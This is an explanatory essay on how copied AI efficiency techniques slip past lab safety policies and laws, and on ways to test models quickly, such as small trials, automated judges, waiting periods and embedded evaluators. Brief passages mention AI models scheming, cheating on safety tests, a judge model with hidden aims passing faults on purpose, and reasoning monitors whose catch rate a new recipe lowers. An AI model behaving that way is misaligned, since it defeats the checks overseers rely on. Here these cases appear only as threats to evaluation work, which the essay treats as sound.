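Under two of the three policies, a lab could have adopted a technique that tripled its effective compute without having to run any extra tests. Anthropic's first policy set tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, but aimed to design them so that a model that passed would still be safe with six times the effective compute. With this buffer, a lab could have underestimated an efficiency gain by a factor of 1.5 and still been within the sixfold limit.

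The buffer didn't work well in practice. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, because it couldn't confidently predict that far ahead with its methods. The new version replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change a model's capabilities.

The calendar part of the rule in Anthropic's first policy required an evaluation every three months. The company finished one round three days late and said the delay had improved its elicitation. Some evaluations had also lacked basic methods, such as giving the model several attempts or letting it reason step by step. Anthropic concluded that the schedule led teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones, so it doubled the interval to six months. This explanation is plausible because skilled people do much of the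 elicitation, though a developer also has an interest in a looser schedule. Requiring a new evaluation after every copied improvement could likewise make the tests less thorough.

### What the companies promise now

Anthropic dropped the fourfold interval when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. Between reports, it must publish an analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than any model whose severe risks it has already analysed publicly. If it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

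The policy would not require a separate analysis of a public model if a copied technique only made training cheaper, or if it weakened refusals but left capability unchanged, as some 4-bit formats did in Kadadekar's tests. The wording for internal models is better suited to such side effects, since a model can become riskier without becoming more capable. But the 30 days run from the company's finding, so people may have been using the model for some time before the analysis appears. The policy also doesn't define "significantly".

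These rules govern published risk analyses, but Anthropic also issues system cards with its releases. It may therefore test a model even when the policy does not require it, out of habit or because of other rules.

Anthropic has also changed which models it compares a new one against. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a new public model had to be significantly more capable than those in the latest Risk Report to trigger the requirement. Since then, the comparison has also included models analysed elsewhere, such as in a system card. A series of models, each only slightly better than the one before, could in principle avoid the requirement. That possibility is limited, because an earlier model counts in the comparison only if Anthropic has published an analysis of it.

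The company also expects to analyse similar models together, and has to justify each grouping. After a change of recipe, it therefore has to settle whether the new model is similar to the earlier ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones, and that the specific training processes are somewhat unlikely to have produced it. A copied reinforcement learning recipe would weaken the support for both claims, even if the new model scored the same on every capability test.

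Efficiency also counts toward Anthropic's threshold for automated research, though that threshold is much higher. A developer reaches it if its models could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. In Anthropic's example, computation and efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the speed, two years of that growth would happen in one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold.

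Suppose a company in such a year also copies a technique that triples its effective compute. Its effective compute then grows 27-fold, which is one and a half times the normal rate. The company would have to subtract the growth due to copying to see whether it was near the threshold, because that growth is not evidence that AI is automating research. This requires the same uncertain multiplier as in the compute example.

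OpenAI's framework of April 2025 also set no fixed interval for new evaluations. It covered every frontier model that OpenAI planned to release, and major internal agents that substantially advanced the frontier of capability. It also covered small updates and distilled models if they brought an unexpectedly large gain in capability, and models whose existing reports no longer reasonably applied because of a significant change in how people could use them. A frontier model pretrained with a copied optimiser would have counted as a new one. A conversion to sparse attention that took little compute might have counted as a small update, and OpenAI would then have needed some tests to find out whether the gain was unexpectedly large.

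Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework relied on regular evaluations of the company's most powerful models to check whether they were approaching a critical capability level. Once a model reached such a level, the company would review a safety case before launching the model externally. For the most advanced levels in AI research, the review also covered large-scale internal use. Adopting a technique changed nothing under these rules unless the regular tests showed that the model had moved closer to a critical level.

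### What the laws add

The EU AI Act directs the European Commission to update its FLOP threshold when necessary to keep up with developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities warrant it. Either power would solve the problem in the compute example, but somebody first has to notice the model, and its developer has to notify the Commission only if the model passes 10²⁵ FLOP.

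For models within the Act's scope, the 2025 code of practice sets out how a developer that signs it can comply. The developer must do a full risk assessment before placing a model on the EU market. During development, it must also run lighter tests, which can be automated, at points it chooses, such as after a certain amount of training computation. A lab can't know about a gain in capability without testing for it, so these points, rather than a known gain, trigger the tests. The code also requires adequate time for evaluation teams and, in most cases, independent outside evaluators.

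The code has a shortcut for a model that is at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher on lightweight capability benchmarks, and must have no known differences in architecture, behaviour or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk. This shortcut would best suit a developer that used a copied technique only to save money.

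Whether it should qualify depends on what "known" means. Z.ai's two attention versions tied on benchmarks, and nobody has published a comparison of their refusals. A lab in that position could truthfully say it knew of no harmful difference, because it had not looked for one. Under a cautious reading of the code, the lab should first run a refusal test, which takes little time.

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the rule of thumb is that a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on the duties of a developer if the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. Changing a model's attention mechanism can take far less computation than that. DeepSeek's switch to sparse attention took about 6% as many tokens as pretraining V3. A company that did the same to a model downloaded from a rival would probably stay well below a third.

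California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to frontier models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report, and write, publish and follow a safety framework.

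SB 53 largely leaves it to that framework to set the content of the tests and how the company decides whether a modification is substantial. If the framework requires few tests after a change in the training recipe, the law adds little beyond disclosure. Efficiency gains can also remove a model from the law's scope. If a developer needed 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model and adopts a technique that cuts compute to a third, it needs only 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below California's threshold but above the European one.

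New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, combined the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold with a training cost above $100 million. A lab whose cost fell from $150 million to $75 million would have left the act's scope even if its FLOP count stayed the same. Low-precision arithmetic could therefore have taken a lab out of scope, which it can't do under a pure FLOP threshold. That version also covered models distilled from a frontier model if they cost more than $5 million to train, which is a sensible way to include student models with low FLOP counts. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

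The table compares the rules for two ways of using a copied threefold technique.

| Rules | Same capability for a third of the computation | Stronger model for the same computation | When the work is due |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No separate risk analysis | Risk analysis if the model is significantly more capable | At public release, or within 30 days of finding a greater risk in internal use |
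| OpenAI, April 2025 | Evaluation if it is a new frontier model | Evaluation | Before release, with some internal agents covered |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Regular evaluations only | Safety case review if the model reaches a critical level | Before external launch, and for some levels before large-scale internal use |
| EU AI Act and code | Nothing if the model falls below 10²⁵ FLOP, unless the Commission designates it | Full assessment above 10²⁵ FLOP | Before the model goes on the EU market, with lighter tests earlier |
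| California's SB 53 | Nothing if the model falls below 10²⁶ FLOP | Report above 10²⁶ FLOP | Before or at release |

Most of the deadlines depend on public release, although companies use their strongest models internally first. In 2025, Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. Some definitions of "deploy" explicitly included internal use, and in most cases they thought the term could mean more than public or commercial release, though a court might disagree. They recommend that before internal use begins, companies test for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals the developer didn't intend, and give selected employees and government agencies a system card.

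### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some company policies also contain conditions about what competitors do. These clauses are about competition, but copying can change whether the conditions hold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The February 2026 version replaced that commitment with company plans, recommendations for the whole industry, and a few promises that depend on rivals. Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

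The promises mostly concern "highly capable" models, defined as those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. The policy doesn't discuss copying, so the last column of this table is an inference.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise | What faster copying would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the significant lead is gone | End the lead sooner, and the promise with it |
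| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed | Add competitors, any one of which could make the condition fail |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | Nothing directly, since the promise is about copying safeguards |

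The first row connects copied efficiency techniques to safety work more clearly than any other part of these rules. If a rival adopted Anthropic's methods and caught up, Anthropic could stop delaying without breaking its policy. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts much the same behaviour.

The promise may seldom apply. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Rivals can adopt a published method within months, and closed labs don't disclose their own, so it is hard to get clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up.

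The clauses may already be in force. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic changed the wording of its stock market launch filing from "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated AI development to "has met" it. The article is AI-written and relays the claim from another organisation, so it is weak evidence. If the claim is right, Anthropic now has to judge how far ahead it is each time it decides whether the clauses require a delay.

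OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and satisfy itself that it was not meaningfully adding to the overall risk. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones. Under clauses like these, if one company used copied methods to reach the frontier without comparable safeguards, several others could relax their own safety requirements.

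Critics objected most to the loss of a firm promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that Anthropic no longer promises not to release unsafe models "if someone else did it first". He credits Anthropic with announcing the change in advance, but argues that people had relied on the old promises and that breaking them makes future agreements harder, both between labs and with governments. In a LessWrong discussion, *responsible scaling policy v3*, one commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment in almost every conversation on the subject. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the rewrite, thinks specific commitments were the wrong strategy from the start and prefers aspirational goals.

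In its new policy, Anthropic promises delays in the first two situations in the table and leaves every other case to its own judgement. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also said in the policy that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the promises don't cover. Press accounts made the policy sound more definite than it is. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. Flexibility, which thezvi calls the new policy's fundamental design principle, is both its advantage and what critics complain about.

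The disagreement depends on what one company's pledge can achieve. If rivals would continue anyway, a pause by one lab changes the overall risk only a little, and Anthropic's reasoning is sound. If a credible pledge makes rivals more willing to promise the same, weakening the pledge does harm that doesn't appear in an assessment of any single model. Faster copying strengthens Anthropic's case for the first view because a lab that pauses loses its lead sooner, but for the same reason it also makes an agreement between labs more valuable.

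The new policy makes it harder for Anthropic to quietly use competitors as an excuse. When an argument about rivals is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. If the company considers industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with rivals, the report must explain how it made that comparison. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that this lets Anthropic signal that the industry's risk is unacceptably high even when it decides to proceed. Such a warning may help legislators, but it doesn't require any additional test or delay.

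In late November 2026, Anthropic voluntarily paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei described the training delay as proactive, not a response to a particular risk. He also called for risk assessments that cover models in internal use, and for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties. A legal requirement of that kind would apply to a lab that adopts a rival's methods, however far behind the leader it was.

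## Ways to adopt quickly and still test properly

A lab that is required to run a new evaluation still has to work out how to do it well in the time it has. It can start much of the work before the main training run by trying the copied technique on small models and seeing whether their behaviour changes.

### Trials with and without the technique

The lab trains two small models on the same data, one with its old recipe and one with the copied technique. It gives both the same safety training and safety tests. Because the models differ only in the technique, any difference in their answers comes from the technique or from chance. If the results are close enough, the lab repeats the comparison with larger models before starting a full run.

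Ruling out chance takes a lot of prompts. If p₁ is the share of harmful answers with the old recipe and p₂ the share with the new one, the lab needs roughly this many prompts per model:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the sum in brackets is 0.0099 + 0.0196 = 0.0295 and the squared difference is 0.0001, so the lab needs about 2,300 prompts per model.

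| Harmful answers, old recipe | Harmful answers, new recipe | Prompts per model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 50% | 90 |
| 1% | 5% | 280 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 1% | 1.2% | 43,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |

A test with 100 prompts per model has less than a 10% chance of detecting a rise in harmful answers from 1% to 2%, so a finding of "no significant difference" means very little. To claim the technique is harmless, a lab should choose a limit in advance, such as a rise of one percentage point, and check whether its data rule out a larger rise. If both models really give harmful answers 1% of the time, the lab needs about 1,550 prompts per model for an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of more than one point.

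Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed, because the lab then only has to count those on which the two disagree. If the new model repeats all of the old one's failures and adds an equal number of new ones, about 800 prompts are enough to detect a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%. If the two models fail on unrelated prompts, the lab still needs 2,300. Kaya's 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 changed its answers in both directions, so a lab shouldn't expect the full reduction.

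A model that fails 1% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing all 300 of a set of independent trials (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so a perfect score on 300 trials only shows that the failure rate is probably below about 1%. The bound is weaker if the trials are correlated. If the 300 trials are 30 prompts with ten attempts each, and the correlation between attempts at the same prompt is 0.5, they are worth about 55 independent trials, and the true rate could be as high as 5%.

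Running more tests also makes false alarms more likely. A lab that runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. It can lower that rate to 0.25% per test, but it then needs about 4,400 prompts instead of 2,300 to detect a rise from 1% to 2%.

The lab should train several models with each recipe, because testing with more prompts doesn't help with the chance differences between training runs. The invented lab's full run used to take 70 days and now takes 35. If it trains three models with each recipe at a hundredth of the full computation and two with each at a tenth, the trials occupy its chips for about 24 days, just over two thirds of the time the technique saves on the first model. Later models trained with the same recipe keep the whole saving, and the lab can run the smallest trials while its engineers are still adapting the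 technique to the full set of chips.

### Effects that change with scale

A side effect may be too small to notice in a small model and still matter in a large one. Suppose a technique adds 0.2 percentage points to the rate of harmful answers at a hundredth of the full computation, and 0.6 points at a tenth. At full scale, the effect will be 1.8 points if it triples with each tenfold increase in computation, or 1.0 if it grows by 0.4 points each time. Results from two sizes aren't enough to distinguish these patterns. The lab might also miss the 0.2-point rise, since detecting an increase from 1% to 1.2% takes 43,000 prompts per model. The 4-bit and Muon studies described earlier already found effects of scale, though on accuracy and forgetting, not on safety.

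Dangerous capabilities are even harder to predict. Small models fail nearly all difficult hacking and biology tasks whichever recipe the lab uses, so the lab can't use equal scores near zero to predict what the full-sized model will be able to do.

Small trials are most useful for rejecting a bad technique early, but the lab still has to test the full-sized model. If it adopts sparse attention or rounded weights, it can compare the converted model with the original at full size. If it adopts a new optimiser, the best practical comparison is usually with the lab's previous model on the same tests.

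### Automated tests and the models that run them

Automation makes it practical to test a model with thousands of prompts. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) reviews studies from 2025 in which automated attackers found more weaknesses than human red-teamers on standard benchmarks, and did so faster and more cheaply. But the attackers searched only for harms the benchmarks' designers had listed, and Gaikwad argues that searching harder doesn't reveal harms missing from the list.

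To demonstrate this, Gaikwad gave a small Llama model 75 harmful requests in English and in five other languages, using one program to translate and another to judge the answers. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but it gave 35 to the 375 requests in other languages (9.3%). The experiment took about two hours on a laptop. The measurement is rough because no native speakers checked the answers, and zero failures in 75 English requests is compatible with a true rate of about 4%. Still, an attacker program restricted to English would have missed all 35 failures. Once someone adds other languages to its list, such a program can search them too. Gaikwad cites MM-ART, an automated method that found up to 195% more safety failures in non-English conversations of several turns than in single English requests.

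The same limit applies to copied techniques. A program that sends only short requests won't reveal what sparse attention skips in long ones. Someone who understands the technique has to think of testing long requests, and the adopting lab has had less time than the originating lab to learn where it fails.

Automated judges make mistakes as well. Suppose a judge misses 10% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. A true rise from 1% to 2% would then appear as 1.9% to 2.8%, and the lab would need about 4,500 prompts per model to detect it, instead of 2,300. Grading by hand is slow. At two minutes an answer, one person would need about four working weeks to grade 2,300 answers from each of two models.

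Developers may have little choice but to use their own models for more of this testing. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that METR found benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If testers worked no faster, they would have about half as much time for each unit of progress. METR's evaluators also have trouble keeping up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

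Models can find faults. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and its models did much of the searching. But a model that judges its successor may share its blind spots. If two judges each miss 10% of harmful answers independently, only 1% get past both, but if the judges come from the same family and miss the same answers, 10% still get through. A judge with hidden aims could also pass faults deliberately.

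A lab can reduce the danger by using a judge from another developer, having people label a sample, and planting known failures among the answers. If the judge catches 90 of 100 planted failures, its true catch rate is probably between 83% and 94%. The lab has to repeat this check after changing the training recipe, because a judge that worked well on the old model's answers may be less accurate on the new model's.

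### Waiting periods

A fixed wait reserves some time for testing even if a manager wants to move on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei (2026) called for legal speed limits on the use of AI to build better AI. As a first experiment, when Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on future models' capabilities during the first 14 days after training. Amodei proposes a legally required initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Häggström (2026) quotes both passages in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

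The difference between 14 days and 90 is larger than it looks. Once the invented lab has adopted the technique, pretraining takes 35 days, adjustment 20 and testing 30. Training therefore ends on day 55, and the next model's training runs from day 85 to day 140. The last column is based on an assumed evaluation of four days of automated tests followed by four weeks of human work.

| Wait | Last day of the wait | Help the model can give its successor | Testing that fits into the wait |
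| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | Day 69 | All of the successor's training | Automated tests and 10 days of human work |
| 60 days | Day 115 | The last 25 days of training | The whole evaluation, with 28 days to spare |
| 90 days | Day 145 | None, because training has finished | The whole evaluation, with 58 days to spare |

A 14-day wait may not delay this lab's next model. A 90-day wait forces the lab to build each model with help from an older one, whose behaviour it has had longer to study. Anthropic may be working faster than the invented lab. METR identified three unreleased models whose training ended in July, August to September, and September to October. If the law had treated each as significantly more capable than the last, a wait of 60 to 90 days would probably have kept each from contributing much to the next.

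Häggström considers the 14-day wait absurdly short. He assumes that six more generations will take AI beyond Anthropic's control and calculates that six waits would delay this by 84 days. The delay would probably be shorter, since the lab can use older models to prepare its next one during each wait. He wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what its rivals do. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He calls the 14 days a small first step, and Anthropic may lengthen the wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

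The 14-day wait limits how Anthropic uses a new model but doesn't require any particular test or stop anyone from adopting a rival's technique. During the wait, Anthropic can use models it has judged safe for internal use in safety and security research, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself draws the line between that work and capability research. Some projects would count as both. Better automatic checks for code, for example, can reveal cheating in a safety test and serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

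Anthropic's other delay came at a more useful time for a lab adopting a new recipe. The company moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January and continued small-scale research in the meantime. It said it wanted to improve alignment and better protect its model weights, and it moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. A lab that delayed pretraining by six weeks could also run the 24 days of small trials described above and reject a bad technique before starting a full run.

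The delay is hard to verify. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date. The company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its stock market filing of 26 October, so the delay was probably real, but it wasn't a new concession. According to Parekh, Amodei notes that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and a six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. If the law required the wait, all the leading companies would be delayed. Amodei's proposals cover only companies at or near the frontier, so a lab that copied their methods but stayed well behind would be exempt.

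### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators who work inside a lab could check claims like these. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving an outside team ongoing access similar to an employee's, as some bank supervisors have at the banks they oversee. He wants the evaluators to assess training processes as well as finished models, which would let them ask about a copied technique before the lab has built a model with it.

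Six people from METR received this access in October 2026. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, they have company laptops, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, for example, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

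METR can publish without permission, but Anthropic may remove customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Many efficiency techniques are details of architecture, so the public might learn that METR was worried about a new technique without learning what it was. METR can describe the kind of information removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

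Outside review with deep access can change a conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A lab that has just adopted a more efficient recipe would benefit from a similar review, because it has to judge for itself whether the gain is large enough to require new tests.

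METR's investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took 11 weeks, more than twice the invented lab's 30-day testing window. Embedded evaluators should be faster with later models because they will already know the systems and the staff. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that six people can keep up. He predicts that they will spend most of their capacity reading internal documents and leave some things unreviewed. A lab could ease the problem by telling the evaluators about every change to its training recipe.

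Evaluators may also get less access than promised. thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs that have let evaluators in don't give them everything an employee gets, because the labs have intellectual property to protect.

### Joint testing by rival labs

Labs can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for alignment in a 2025 pilot exercise. Felstead (2025), who cites the pilot in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that such testing helps labs find faults that their own tests miss.

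Joint testing also lets the lab that developed a copied technique test its own model and the adopting lab's model with the same prompts, software and judges. Differences in these make system cards hard to compare. The lab that developed the technique may also know from experience where it causes trouble. The adopting lab only has to let its rival send questions to the model, without revealing its weights or code.

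A rival could train on the answers, but ten thousand test prompts would reveal very little compared with the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic says Chinese companies collected from Claude. A more serious weakness is that the labs may not grade each other's models fairly. Both have a reason to be lenient, and a lab that wants to slow a rival down has a reason to be harsh. Publishing the prompts and answers, or giving them to an independent body, would let others check the grading.

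Felstead also suggests that labs pool computing power for safety work and build models together for testing. For efficiency techniques, labs could share one set of small models trained with and without a popular optimiser. If five labs adopted the optimiser, they could share the first trials instead of each spending 24 days on them. Each lab would still have to test its own full-sized model.

### Safety cases before training continues

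Amodei suggests a system of checkpoints in which a model that reached a certain level of capability could not advance or go into use until there was evidence of specific safety properties, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. A safety case would suit that evidence because it has to state which result supports which claim. If the developer later changes the training recipe, it can then look for the claims that depend on the old one.

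For example, a safety case might rely on a monitor that catches 90% of cheating by reading the model's reasoning. If a copied reinforcement learning recipe cuts that to 50%, undetected cheating becomes five times as common even if the model cheats no more often. A good safety case would list the catch rate as an assumption, so the lab would know to measure it again before continuing.

Such a requirement could stop training for days if the lab only has to repeat a few measurements, or for weeks if people have to rewrite the argument and get it reviewed by outsiders. Before pretraining, the lab also has results only from older or smaller models, so its argument is subject to all the uncertainty of small trials. Checkpoints during training give better evidence, though later training can still change the model's behaviour.

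A determined company could meet the requirement with a weak document. thezvi raises this objection to risk assessments in general. He asks who would decide whether they were good enough, and doubts that regulators could write rules that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He claims that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another as its real policy. A reviewer with inside access and the power to block further training would make gaming harder. Amodei's legislative principles would give the authorities the power to block training.

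### Publishing the tests with the method

Labs that publish an efficiency technique usually report results for training loss and ability. They could add safety results from the same experiments. Running 2,300 safety prompts on each of Z.ai's two attention versions, with 1,000-token answers, would have generated 4.6 million tokens, about 0.02% of the number Z.ai used to train the model for sparse attention.

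A useful release would contain the prompts, the judge, the software settings and the results with and without the technique, including unfavorable ones. Adopters could then run the same tests on their own models from the first day. Gaikwad recommends that benchmark releases state which languages, jurisdictions and conditions of use they cover and which they leave out. For sparse attention, they should also state the text lengths covered.

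Published prompts end up in training data, and some biology or hacking questions are too dangerous to publish. A lab could release the method with a harmless sample of questions and leave a confidential set with an outside institute. Publication could make an adopting lab's evaluation worse if that lab relies on the originating lab's good results without rerunning the tests.

Amodei believes that companies adopt each other's safety practices, partly because published methods spread and partly because companies compete for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then almost always become much more interested in it. This is his own description, without figures, and he has an incentive to believe that his company's strategy works. Still, it suggests one reason for an originating lab to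 publish safety results that mainly benefit others.

### Antitrust, secrecy and competition

American antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on. Felstead is concerned about agreements to limit output, divide markets or exchange sensitive information, among other things. A pact between labs to wait 90 days carries the most legal risk, because it deliberately delays new products. Until 2024, joint guidelines from the US competition authorities recognised the benefits of some collaboration between competitors. Felstead argues that even a mistaken fear of prosecution can discourage labs from cooperating, and he favours clearer guidance and legal safe harbours. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination need government support, including limited exemptions from antitrust rules.

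Most of the measures here don't need an antitrust exemption. A lab can run its own trials, admit evaluators or publish its tests without agreeing on anything with a rival, and a waiting period set by law applies without any agreement between companies. Joint testing is a less clear case, but an independent body could reduce the legal risk by passing on safety results and withholding information about prices and launch dates.

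Secrecy is a harder problem. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is unusually direct evidence about copying, rather than competition in general, because fear of imitation made a safety assessment harder for others to check.

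In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents deep access for evaluators as the alternative to publishing sensitive information, such as training details.

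Withholding safety evidence to keep a training recipe from rivals is reasonable when the evidence consists of the recipe itself. It is less convincing for most test results. A lab can report, for example, that refusals changed by less than one point over 2,300 prompts after a change of optimiser, without naming the optimiser. The argument hardly applies to techniques the lab has already published, since rivals have the recipe.

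Publishing safety results can still put the originating lab at a competitive disadvantage. If the results save a rival the 24 days of small trials, the rival may launch up to 24 days earlier. The originating lab can reduce this disadvantage by releasing its tests immediately and its detailed results only after its own launch. A rival that was going to skip the trials saves no time from the results, and it has less excuse not to run the tests if they are ready-made.
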